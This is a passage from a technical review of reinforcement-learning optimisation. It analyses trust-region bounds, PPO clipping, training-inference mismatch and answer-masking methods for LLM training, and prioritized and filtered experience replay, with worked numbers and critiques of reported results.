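$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi, \tilde\pi)$$

The surrogate $L_\pi(\tilde\pi)$, like the 0.852 in the example, is the old policy's reward plus the new policy's advantage in the states that the old policy visits. In the penalty, $\varepsilon$ is now the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. It is squared because the new policy can depart from the old one at any of those steps, and each departure can affect all the steps after it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}$ is the KL divergence between the two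 policies in the state where it is largest.

When the two policies are the same, the penalty is zero and both sides of the bound are equal. Any update that raises the right-hand side above that value must therefore raise the actual reward, so a learner that followed the bound exactly would never get worse.

In practice the penalty is far too large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the constant in front of the divergence is 39,600. If the reward per step is at most 1, no policy's discounted return can exceed 100, yet a divergence of 0.01 in a single state gives a penalty of 396. A surrogate gain of 1 offsets the penalty for a divergence of only 0.000025. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that this penalty would make the steps very small. Their algorithm replaces it with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, averaged over visited states, which they call a heuristic. *Constrained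 Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that the averaged limit does bound how much one update can reduce performance. The original bound is still the starting point for new language-model methods such as *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026).

### PPO clipping, case by case

PPO approximates the trust region with a rule for single samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise

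$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\min\left(\rho \hat A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,\hat A\right)\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the importance ratio, $\hat A$ the estimated advantage and $c$ the clipping limit, often 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the band from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest edge of the band. Since the edge is a constant, a sample has no gradient when the minimum selects the clipped term.

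| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Gradient stays | Gradient stays | Gradient is zero |
| Negative advantage | Gradient is zero | Gradient stays | Gradient stays, with no upper limit |

PPO drops the gradient for a good action whose probability has already risen by more than 20 per cent, and for a bad action whose probability has already fallen by more than 20 per cent. It keeps the gradient when a good action has become that much less likely or a bad one that much more likely, because the update would then undo a change in the wrong direction. The size of the gradient is proportional to the advantage times the ratio of the new probability to the old. For a good action that has become less likely, this ratio is below 0.8, so the gradient is modest. For a bad action that has become more likely, the ratio can be arbitrarily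 large, and PPO does not limit it.

Every ratio starts at exactly 1, so PPO clips nothing on the first gradient step after collecting data. Some samples leave the clipping band once earlier minibatches have moved the policy. If a sample's ratio has left the band in the direction that improves the objective, its gradient becomes zero, so it stops pushing the policy further. Clipping can't prevent a single step from overshooting, and a zero gradient doesn't pull the policy back afterwards. But clipping makes it safer to train on one batch several times, which reduces the amount of experience PPO needs.

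To test the rule, Schulman and colleagues trained agents on seven simulated robot tasks for a million time steps each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average score was −0.39. Clipping at 0.2 raised it to 0.82, compared with 0.76 for a tighter limit of 0.1 and 0.70 for a looser limit of 0.3. The best penalty on KL divergence, whose strength was doubled or halved to keep the divergence of each update near a target, scored 0.74.

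All of these runs used the same amount of experience, so the differences in score reflect sample efficiency. But the unclipped agent's negative score reflects a failure more than slow learning, because on one task it ended up far worse than a random policy. Schulman and colleagues tuned the clipping limit and the penalty but not the learning rate, so a lower learning rate might have prevented this failure. Comparing the three clipping limits is more informative about speed. The middle limit scored highest, so beyond some point a stricter filter slows learning.

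PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 of 49 Atari games, and ACER, a method that also learns from stored experience, had the highest in 18. This measure favors fast learning. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19. The two algorithms differ in many ways besides clipping, so clipping may not be the cause of either result.

### When two programs disagree about one policy

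PPO assumes that a ratio of 1 means no drift. This often fails for language models because an inference engine built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the answers, while a separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the gradients. Even with the same weights, the two engines give the same token slightly different probabilities because they add numbers in different orders and at different precision. The order matters because computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digits.

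*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) therefore separates three policies: the one that wrote the answer, the same weights as the training engine computes them, and the policy under training. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* splits the importance ratio to match:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{infer}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{train}}}}_{\text{update ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{infer}}}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}$$

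Suppose the inference engine gave a token probability 0.10, the training engine gives it 0.12 with the same weights, and later updates raise it to 0.15. The mismatch ratio is 1.2 and the update ratio is 1.25, so the full ratio is 1.5. If the training software uses the training engine to compute the probabilities both before and after the updates, its clipping rule applies to 1.25 instead of 1.5.

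According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the lag between policies grows with the update, while the numerical discrepancy stays roughly fixed. Sampling settings add another gap. Top-p sampling, for example, excludes the least likely tokens before drawing, so the probabilities the engine reports may not be the ones it used.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable. They send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which experts a token reaches, so its probability may jump. Li, Liu and colleagues, whose masking method the next part describes, give an example in which the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the training engine gives it 0.001. They report a ratio of about 900, but these probabilities make it 1/900. The ratio is 900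 if the two probabilities are reversed, and this is the dangerous case because PPO leaves it unclipped when the token is in a wrong answer. The rounding error then makes the gradient hundreds of times too large.

Engineers can remove much of the mismatch without discarding any data. *DeepSeek-V3.2* records which experts each token used during generation and enforces the same choice in training, a step its developers found crucial for stability. It also records which tokens top-p sampling excluded and excludes the same ones in training. *FP8-RL* (2026) suggests using the FP16 number format in both the generation and training engines, because it rounds less coarsely than the more common BF16.

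*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) goes furthest by making the two engines agree to the last bit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model passed 60 per cent accuracy within 20 training steps and reached 73 per cent. It reached only 60 per cent with ordinary BF16 engines and 68 per cent with a partial fix. Training clearly sped up without a filter, so some of the benefit that researchers credit to masks may come from compensating for a software fault, in which case it would shrink once the engines agree.

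### Trust Region Masking

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, examine whether the trust-region guarantee still holds when answers are thousands of tokens long. They measure the surrogate's error, the gap between the improvement it predicts and the actual improvement, when an answer's reward lies between 0 and 1.

The classical bound adds up one contribution per token. Let $D_{\text{tok}}$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it runs from 0 to 1. At token $t$, the two policies' expected advantages can differ by at most $2D_{\text{tok}}$. The text before that token may itself have shifted, by up to $(t-1)D_{\text{tok}}$. Multiplying these, doubling, and summing over all $T$ tokens gives

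$$|\text{error}| \;\le\; 2T(T-1)\,D_{\text{tok}}^2 \;\le\; T(T-1)\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence at any token. Suppose an answer has 4,096 tokens and the policies are very close, with $\delta = 0.0001$. The bound is then 1,677. Since the reward can't exceed 1, such a bound rules out nothing.

Li and colleagues tighten it by noticing that the shift in the preceding text cannot keep growing with $t$. It can never exceed $D_{\text{seq}}$, the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over whole answers. This gives

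$$|\text{error}| \;\le\; 4T\,D_{\text{tok}}\,D_{\text{seq}}$$

With $D_{\text{tok}} = 0.005$ and $D_{\text{seq}} = 0.05$, the bound for 4,096 tokens is 4.1. Li and colleagues call this a 409-fold improvement, but they compare bounds computed from different inputs. The classical bound is 839 with the same total variation distances, and the new bound is 8.2 with KL divergences alone, so the improvement is about 205-fold when both bounds use the same inputs. They also describe the guarantee as non-vacuous, although 4.1 is about four times the maximum reward of 1. With these distances, the bound drops below 1 only for answers shorter than 1,000 tokens.

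The tighter bound still depends on the single worst token. Suppose two policies agree everywhere except in one context, which comes up once in 10,000 answers, and the KL divergence there is 1. The divergence summed over an average answer is 0.0001, yet the largest divergence is 1. A small average therefore can't certify a small maximum. Masking the offending token doesn't help either, because that changes the gradient but not the distance between the two policies. From this Li and colleagues conclude that one bad token should disqualify the whole answer. Their algorithm, TRM, works as follows:

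1. While generating, the inference engine stores its probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every token.
2. The training engine processes the same answers and computes its own probabilities.
3. The algorithm computes the exact KL divergence at every token.
4. It drops an answer if any token's divergence exceeds a threshold. A variant uses the average over the answer instead, and a combined version applies both tests.
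5. It adds up the gradients of the remaining answers and divides by the size of the full batch, so that dropping some answers does not give the others more weight.

If storing full distributions takes too much memory, Li and colleagues suggest estimating the divergence from the sampled token alone, as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln \rho)^2$. With a threshold of 0.05, the algorithm then drops any answer containing a token whose ratio $\rho$ is below 0.73 or above 1.37. The formal results require the exact divergence.

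The tests of TRM used Qwen3-8B-Base, an eight-billion-parameter model with no earlier reinforcement learning. It trained with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per question, vLLM as the inference engine and FSDP as the training engine. Its score was its average accuracy over 32 answers to each AIME 2025 question. PPO clipping made training less stable than plain importance weighting did, and the gap between the two engines grew. A limit of 0.05 on the largest divergence kept training stable, as did a limit of 0.001 on the average. Looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 each failed on their own but worked together, since the limit on the largest divergence catches outliers and the limit on the average catches slow accumulation.

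In this experiment, masking prevented a collapse. Li and colleagues present training curves from one model and do not measure how much sooner a masked run reaches a given accuracy than a stable unmasked run. The thresholds are also far looser than the divergence used to calculate the theoretical bounds. A limit of 0.05 is 500 times that divergence and would raise the bound of 8.2 to about 183 if everything else stayed the same.

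According to a remark in the paper, the theoretical guarantee requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context the policy can reach, not just in the answers that survive the filter. The mask can't restore this guarantee, because it drops answers only when the condition has already failed. Even a tiny rejection rate isn't reassuring, since the rejected answers have extreme ratios and can carry much of the total weight.

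Li and colleagues name two remaining uses. The share of accepted answers serves as a diagnostic, which they recommend keeping above 70 per cent. Dropping answers with extreme ratios also steadies the gradient by removing the largest source of variance and the most destructive updates. Another theorem needs no condition on unseen contexts, but it subtracts the rejection rate from the guaranteed improvement. At a rejection rate of 30 per cent, it subtracts 0.3 from an improvement that can't exceed 1, before counting any other error.

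TRM's main rule also rejects long answers more often than short ones. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, about 90 per cent of 1,000-token answers pass, but only 37 per cent of 10,000-token answers do. Hard problems often need long reasoning, so the filter removes many of the answers that matter most. The proposed fix averages $|\rho_t - 1|$ over the answer, giving less weight to tokens near the end, where a deviation affects little later text. A simpler version uses the plain average and takes three lines of code. For this version, Li and colleagues recommend a limit between 0.03 and 0.10, much looser than the 0.005 that RollVerify needed. Averaging weakens the theory, because an average can hide a single extreme token.

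### Masking by the average drift of an answer

*DeepSeek-V3.2* also averages over tokens, but it keeps the sign of each change. It masks an answer with a negative advantage when

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)} > \delta$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the inference engine reported, so the measure includes both policy lag and numerical mismatch. The sum is large when the current policy has become much less likely to give the answer. An average of 0.05 means that a typical token's probability has fallen by about 5 per cent.

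DeepSeek argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while wrong answers it would no longer give can mislead it. The mask also makes it safer to generate a large batch and split it into several updates, which can indirectly speed up training. But DeepSeek gives no figures, and its evidence is only about collapse.

The rule would probably miss the rounding error that worries Li and colleagues. One token with a ratio of 900 changes the average of a 4,096-token answer by only 0.0017, and in the direction that makes masking less likely. Increases and decreases also cancel, so if one token has become ten times more likely and another ten times less likely, their signed average is zero.

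Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CARM*, removed the cancellation by taking the absolute value of each logarithm before averaging:

$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |\ln \rho_t|\right)$$

For the two tokens with ratios of 10 and 0.1, the score $s$ is 10, while a signed average gives 1. CARM drops an answer when $s$ exceeds a threshold such as 1.02. At that threshold, at most 8.9 per cent of the tokens in an accepted answer can have ratios outside 0.8 to 1.28.

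Cancellation was common. In a batch of 1,024 unfiltered answers, CARM rejected 195 that a two-sided rule based on the signed average accepted, and accepted only one that the two-sided rule rejected. Zhang and colleagues trained two models with each filter, using three random seeds, and kept token-level clipping in every run. The mathematics scores below are averages over three years of AIME and a harder test, and the code scores are averages over four benchmarks.

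| Filter | What it drops | 4B model, mathematics | 9B model, mathematics | 9B model, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra mask | Nothing | 43.69 | 64.13 | 58.44 |
| IcePop | Single tokens on which the engines disagree | 36.91 | 57.90 | 65.43 |
| TRM | Answers with an extreme token | 54.80 | 66.92 | 61.52 |
| Signed average | Answers with large net drift | 61.59 | 67.29 | 65.28 |
| CARM | Answers with large absolute drift | 63.45 | 70.42 | 68.31 |

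In the mathematics runs, CARM masked more than half of all answers (54.5 per cent for the smaller model and 52.3 for the larger) and still reached the best average. The signed rule masked almost the same share, so which answers were masked explains the difference between the two better than how many were. TRM masked more and scored lower. CARM's runs accepted far fewer than the 70 per cent of answers that Li and colleagues recommend, so its gains don't come from a valid trust-region guarantee.

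These scores show that a model can learn more from a selected half of its answers than from all of them, but not how much sooner it reaches a given score. Like any filter applied after the rollout, CARM still requires generating every answer. The 20-point gap for the smaller model may partly reflect problems in the unmasked run rather than faster learning in the masked one.

One of the tests bears on DeepSeek's design. When Zhang and colleagues applied CARM's mask only to answers with negative advantages, the 9B model's average over the three AIME years fell from 75.6 to 60.3, below the 70.4 it averaged in the main comparison with no extra mask. Their explanation is that a correct answer can be just as stale as a wrong one. Another possibility is that removing only negative advantages leaves the batch with a positive average advantage, the reverse of the problem that Deng and colleagues fixed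 by recentring. The test used CARM's score and threshold, so it casts doubt on filtering by sign but does not directly test DeepSeek's rule.

### Spending a budget along the answer

Dropping a whole answer also discards the tokens that came before the policies diverged. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, return to masking single tokens but make the limit depend on each token's position and on the tokens before it. Their method, CPPO, does this because early deviations do more damage. In a 1,000-token answer, a change at the first token alters the context of 999 later tokens, while a change at token 900 alters the context of only 100.

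CPPO always keeps an update that would bring a token's ratio closer to 1. It keeps any other update only if

$$w_t D_t \;\le\; \min\left(m,\; m + b\,W_{t-1} - S_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $D_t$ is the total variation distance at token $t$, estimated from the 20 most likely tokens. The weight $w_t$ falls steadily from 1 at the start of the answer to 0.8 at the end, which loosens the limit for late tokens. $S_{t-1}$ is the weighted drift so far, $W_{t-1}$ is the sum of the weights so far, $m$ is the limit for one token and $b$ is the allowed average.

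With $m = 0.15$ and $b = 0.015$, the first token may differ from the old policy by up to 0.15. If each of the first ten tokens has a distance of 0.025, their total is 0.25. This exceeds the ten-token allowance of $10b = 0.15$ by 0.10, so the limit for the next token falls to 0.05. The limit recovers if later tokens stay close to the old policy.

Mao and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models and reported each method's best average score on AIME 2024 to 2026 within the same number of training steps. DPPO, the closest comparison, uses the same distance and per-token limit as their method, but not the weights or the running budget.

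| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with clipping | 27.91 | 8.89 | 23.96 | 38.19 |
| DPPO | 28.19 | 10.90 | 28.89 | 49.23 |
| TRM, largest divergence | 25.21 | 9.72 | 26.73 | 20.27 |
| TRM, average divergence | 26.87 | 11.70 | 27.98 | 48.96 |
| CPPO | 31.88 | 12.78 | 31.11 | 54.79 |

The comparison with DPPO is the best evidence here that a better-placed filter speeds up learning. With the same training budget, CPPO scored 1.9 to 5.6 points higher, and on the three base models it stayed ahead throughout training. However, the figures don't show how many steps it saved, and choosing the best checkpoint by test score slightly inflates every method's results. In the 30B column, the methods differ partly in whether training collapsed, as it did for CISPO, which has no score there.

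Several controls support the design. Either mechanism alone beat DPPO, and both together did best. When Mao and colleagues shuffled the position-dependent limits among the tokens, the score fell, so the order of the limits matters, not just their variety. They also found that the thresholds from TRM's combined rule beat DPPO when applied as a running budget, but only matched it when used to mask whole answers.

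TRM's strict rule scored low on the 30B model, whereas TRM beat the unmasked run in all of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Length bias may explain the low score. The 30B model could write up to about 16,000 tokens, twice the limit for the other three models, and longer answers have more chances to break the rule. The averaging version of TRM, which avoids most of that bias, scored 48.96 on the same model.

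CPPO's success does not contradict the argument that one bad token spoils the whole answer, because that argument concerns the guarantee, and none of these methods operates where a guarantee holds. At the settings above, with a maximum reward of 1, CPPO's own theorem allows an error of more than 300,000 for an 8,000-token answer. The theorem also assumes that the two policies stay within the limits, which masking gradients cannot ensure. Early tokens were the right ones to restrict, as the theory implied, but the evidence that restricting them helps comes from the experiments.

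## Replay: repeating surprises or forgetting distant experience

Huang and colleagues trained on answers that were at most 12 updates old. Many game-playing and robot-control agents learn from much older experience, which they keep in a replay buffer. The buffer stores transitions, each with a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. Once the buffer is full, each new transition replaces the oldest one. For every update, the algorithm draws a random batch from the buffer.

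Replay makes better use of experience in two ways. It trains on random batches, which breaks up the correlation between consecutive transitions, and it lets a rare event, such as a first success, contribute to many updates instead of one.

The drawback of replay is that the data grow old. DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that learned to play Atari video games, keeps a million transitions and draws 32 of them after every four new ones. It therefore replays each transition eight times on average. The average draw is half a million transitions old, and the network has changed about 125,000 times since that transition was collected.

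DQN can still learn from such data because it estimates action values. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest value. Training reduces the TD error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next situation. The formula contains no action probabilities, so it doesn't matter which policy chose the action. But old policies still determine which situations fill the buffer. If the agent no longer visits most of them, the network spends much of its training on predictions it no longer needs.

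Two methods improve on random draws in opposite ways. One repeats the transitions that the network predicted worst, and the other ignores those that the current policy would be unlikely to produce.

### Prioritized experience replay

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the case for repeating surprises with a toy task. An agent must choose the right one of two actions $n$ times in a row to earn a reward, and any wrong action ends the episode. With $n = 10$, random play succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. At first, the most useful transition to learn from is the last one of a successful attempt. Once the network has learned its value, the transition before it becomes informative, and so on back to the start. Random sampling rarely picks the most useful transition, and an oracle that always picked it needed exponentially fewer updates than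 random sampling did.

No real agent has such an oracle, so prioritized experience replay (PER) uses the size of the TD error instead. It draws transition $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ gives every transition some chance of being sampled. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly sampling favors high-priority transitions, and $\alpha = 0$ gives uniform sampling. A second version sets $p_i$ to 1 divided by the transition's rank by error, which makes it insensitive to outliers. New transitions start with the highest priority so that the network trains on each of them at least once.

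Frequent draws of surprising transitions bias the value estimates. PER corrects for this by multiplying each update by an importance weight,

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N \, P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of stored transitions. PER then divides all weights by the largest one, so they can only shrink an update. With the paper's settings of $\alpha = 0.6$ and an initial $\beta$ of 0.4, a transition with an error of 1 comes up about 16 times as often as one with an error of 0.01. Its weight is only a third as large, so the preference is about fivefold in effect. During training, $\beta$ rises to 1, which cancels the preference on average.

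Even with a full correction, PER differs from uniform replay because the network takes many small steps on a surprising transition instead of a few large ones. It recomputes the gradient each time, which reduces the harm from curvature. Schaul and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, since transitions with large errors produce larger gradients. PER thus limits step size, even though it selects data in the opposite way to a conservative filter.

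On a scale where random play scores 0 and human play 100, PER raised DQN's median score over 49 Atari games from 48 to 106 and improved scores in 41 of them. Added to Double DQN, a variant that reduces overestimated values, it raised the median over 57 games from 111 to 128. Schaul and colleagues also found that PER matched the median performance of a full Double DQN run after 38 per cent of the training time, or 47 per cent with the ranked version.

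Atari suited the method partly because the games are nearly deterministic, so a large error usually means there is something to learn. DQN also clips rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1, which keeps extreme values from dominating an update. Schaul and colleagues suspect this clipping is why the ranked version had no advantage.

### Remember and Forget Experience Replay

Novati and Koumoutsakos (2018), in *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay*, proposed nearly the opposite rule for robot control. Their method, ReF-ER, computes the importance ratio $\rho$ of each transition it draws. It sets the transition's gradient to zero unless the ratio lies within a band:

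$$\frac{1}{c_{\max}} < \rho < c_{\max}, \qquad c_{\max}(t) = 1 + \frac{C}{1 + A t}$$

Here $t$ counts time steps, $C = 4$ and $A = 5 \times 10^{-7}$. The band narrows from 0.2–5 at the start to 0.33–3 after two million steps and 0.6–1.67 after ten million. Early in training, even an inaccurate gradient is likely to improve the policy, while later fine-tuning needs data close to the current policy. Unlike PPO's clipping, this rule ignores the sign of the advantage, and it cancels the value network's gradient as well as the policy's.

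ReF-ER's second rule pulls the policy towards the behaviour in the buffer, using the gradient of the KL divergence between them. If more than a tenth of the buffer lies outside the band, the method gradually gives this pull more weight and ordinary learning less. Otherwise it shifts the weight back.

The first rule doesn't work well alone, because small policy changes can produce extreme ratios when an action has many components. Suppose a humanoid robot's action has 17 components, each with random exploration noise of standard deviation 0.2. If the policy shifts the average of every component by 0.1, about 63 per cent of the old actions fall outside the opening band, compared with fewer than 1 in 500 for an action with a single component. A filter without the penalty can therefore discard most of the buffer, which shrinks the effective batch and makes the results unreliable.

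Novati and Koumoutsakos tested ReF-ER with three learning algorithms on simulated robot tasks, using five random seeds. One of them, DDPG, trains a value network to score actions and a policy network to choose high-scoring ones. With ordinary replay, DDPG's policy swung between the extremes of the allowed actions, and on the humanoid task its KL divergence from the stored behaviour oscillated around 100. ReF-ER made the divergence fall smoothly and greatly improved performance, especially on the humanoid and ant tasks. PER generally did worse than uniform replay.

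ReF-ER also let an agent combine a large buffer with nearly on-policy data. V-RACER, a policy-gradient algorithm that Novati and Koumoutsakos designed for these tests, stored 262,144 transitions, 128 times as many as PPO collects per round. By the end of training, its divergence from the stored behaviour was similar to PPO's, and it earned much higher rewards. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement.

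A lower learning rate can partly achieve the same effect. For ACER, another algorithm with replay, cutting the rate to a tenth reduced the KL divergence by several orders of magnitude and greatly changed performance. But a small change in a network's weights can still change its behaviour a lot, and ReF-ER measures that behaviour directly.

Restricting the policy sometimes slowed learning. On the Swimmer and HumanoidStandup tasks, DDPG with ordinary replay was faster to find policies that switch between full force in one direction and full force in the other. Allowing fewer transitions outside the band also tended to delay learning. The paper compares learning curves but does not give a single figure for the speed-up.

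PER can speed up learning by making fewer updates on values that the network already predicts well. ReF-ER can do so by making fewer updates on actions that the agent has largely abandoned, which lets the value network distinguish more finely among the actions the agent might take next.

### What a large TD error can mean

A large TD error can come from a value the network hasn't learned or from noise. Suppose an action pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and the network correctly predicts 0.5. Every transition then has an error of 0.5, and more training won't reduce it. With $\alpha = 0.6$, PER would draw each of these transitions about ten times as often as one with an error of 0.01.

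Priorities also go out of date. PER updates a transition's priority only when it draws that transition, because recomputing a million errors after every step would take too much computation. A transition that once had a small error may therefore go unused for a long time, even if later updates to the network have made its prediction wrong.

Another problem comes from the loss function. *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (2020) proved that non-uniform sampling has the same average gradient as uniform sampling with a different loss. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to $|\delta|$. Sampling multiplies its contribution by $|\delta|^{\alpha}$ and the importance weight multiplies it by $|\delta|^{-\alpha\beta}$, so if the priorities are up to date, PER in effect minimises

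$$|\delta|^{\,2 + \alpha - \alpha\beta}$$

At PER's initial settings the exponent is 2.36, which gives outliers more influence than a squared error does. For example, if an action gives a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, its true value is 0.1, which is also the estimate that minimises the squared error. With an exponent of 2.36, the minimising estimate is about 0.17. The bias disappears as $\beta$ reaches 1, but until then it can affect which actions the agent takes and so which data it collects.

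Loss-adjusted prioritized replay (LAP), a correction from the same work, stops the gradient from growing once an error exceeds 1 and gives every transition with an error below 1 the same priority. LAP still replays transitions with large errors more often, but it no longer gives them extra weight in the average update.

### Different data for values and for the policy

Even a real gap in what the value network has learned may be a poor guide for changing the policy. Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, compare the problem to a student learning from a teacher who doesn't know the subject. In algorithms such as DDPG, the policy network (the actor) learns from the scores the value network (the critic) gives its actions. If the scores are wrong, the policy learns to choose the wrong actions.

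Their argument starts from the true values $Q^\pi$, for which the TD error is zero in a deterministic task. Subtracting this zero from the network's own TD error gives

$$\delta = \left[Q^\pi(s,a) - Q(s,a)\right] + \gamma\left[Q(s',a') - Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

If $\delta$ isn't zero, the network must be wrong about the current action, the next one, or both. Saglam and colleagues conclude that the policy gradient computed from such a transition can diverge from the true one.

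A small $\delta$ doesn't prove that the values are right, because the two errors can cancel. The policy gradient can also be correct even when $\delta$ is large. DDPG and its successors adjust the policy along the slope of the value estimate, and a network that overrates every action by the same amount still has the correct slope. The support for the method therefore comes mainly from its experiments.

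The method, LA3P, divides each update into two halves:

1. It draws half a batch uniformly and trains both networks on it.
2. It draws another half-batch that favours large TD errors and trains only the value network on it.
3. It draws a separate half-batch that favours small TD errors and trains only the policy on it.

The shared half keeps the value network from learning about situations the policy never trains on. The value network also uses LAP's corrected loss. The table gives the average reward over ten random seeds after a million steps with TD3, an improved version of DDPG.

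| Replay rule | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4,029 | 7,825 | 2,857 | 4,802 | 3,312 |
| PER | 4,104 | 7,035 | 2,802 | 4,916 | 3,221 |
| LAP | 4,653 | 10,053 | 3,146 | 4,998 | 3,700 |
| LA3P | 5,197 | 11,225 | 3,563 | 5,131 | 4,777 |

PER scored about the same as uniform sampling, while LA3P scored highest on all five tasks. Results with a second algorithm, SAC, suggest that correcting the loss is not enough. With SAC, LAP scored below uniform sampling on Ant (2,934 against 3,520) and Hopper (2,324 against 3,026), while LA3P scored 4,539 on Ant and 3,918 on Hopper.

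Tests that removed one part at a time complicate this explanation. Removing the corrected loss lowered scores the most on all four tasks tested, although Saglam and colleagues call the shared half-batch the most important part. On HalfCheetah, the score fell from 11,225 to 4,580 without the corrected loss, but only to 10,483 without the shared half-batch.

The researchers regarded low-error sampling for the policy as the core of the method, but they never tested the method without it. A version that mixed uniform and prioritized batches but gave the policy no low-error data would have tested the central claim directly. Low-error data alone clearly works poorly, since replacing the uniform half with more of it cut the Ant score to 3,485. LA3P also recalculates priorities across the whole buffer at every update, so learning more from each step of experience does not guarantee a shorter training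 time.

### Later tests of prioritisation

*Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) tested PER with and without neural networks. When a table stored each value separately, PER helped rewards spread back to earlier situations, much as in the toy task. With neural networks, where an update for one situation also changes the predictions for others, PER could cause large spikes in error. Using expected TD errors to reduce noise, or updating the network's targets less often, could prevent the spikes but generally did not make PER better than uniform replay. When the agents had to choose actions as well as predict values, no prioritized version was consistently best.

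Even where PER reduces the experience an agent needs, it can make training slower. In *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), an agent balancing a pole on a cart learned in fewer episodes with PER. But training took about two minutes, compared with 20 seconds for uniform replay, and the final agent was not always as good. Uniform sampling was already sufficient for such a small task.

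Researchers have continued to revise the method. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) bases priorities on uncertainty instead of the raw TD error. *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) gives the policy and value networks separate batches, as LA3P partly does, and uses TD-error priorities for the value network. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (2026) replaces TD error with leverage scores, which measure how much a record stands out from the rest of the data. It cites TD error's noise, outdated priorities and uneven results in robot control.

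The broadest recent comparison suggests that the age of the data often matters more than how surprising it is. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) tested a sampling rule in which a transition's chance of being drawn falls smoothly with age. In a full buffer, the newest transition was 1,024 times as likely to be drawn as the oldest, but every transition could still be drawn. On 29 humanoid tasks with many simulations running in parallel, agents using this rule learned up to 1.35 times as fast per unit of experience as those using uniform replay, while PER performed about the same as uniform replay. On 56 Atari games, the recency rule raised DQN's average score over the course of training by 18.9 per cent.

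The benefit was largest when the algorithm drew few stored transitions for each new one. In a single-task setting with 512 draws per new transition, the gain was only 1.2 per cent, because even uniform sampling used plenty of recent data.

Korniak and colleagues found that diversity mattered too when they compared three rules that drew transitions of the same average age and measured performance over the whole of training. Compared with uniform replay from a million transitions, the smooth rule did 12.9 per cent better, uniform replay from only the newest 300,000 or so did 4.6 per cent better, and a rule that drew too often from a small recent window did 41.4 per cent worse. A retuned version of that last rule did well in other tests. In preliminary experiments, discarding transitions according to their value, advantage or novelty worked no better than discarding the oldest.

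### Buffer size and fresh data

The success of the smaller buffer fits an earlier result. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, found that the usual buffer of a million transitions could slow learning badly. Suppose a full buffer holds $m$ transitions and the algorithm draws one per step. The chance that a new transition comes up within $k$ steps (where $k$ is at most $m$) is

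$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^k$$

If the agent replays one transition per step, drawn uniformly from the buffer, the chance of replaying a particular transition within 100 steps is 63 per cent for a buffer of 100 and 0.01 per cent for a buffer of a million. Until an important transition is replayed, the agent continues with its old behaviour and collects less useful data.

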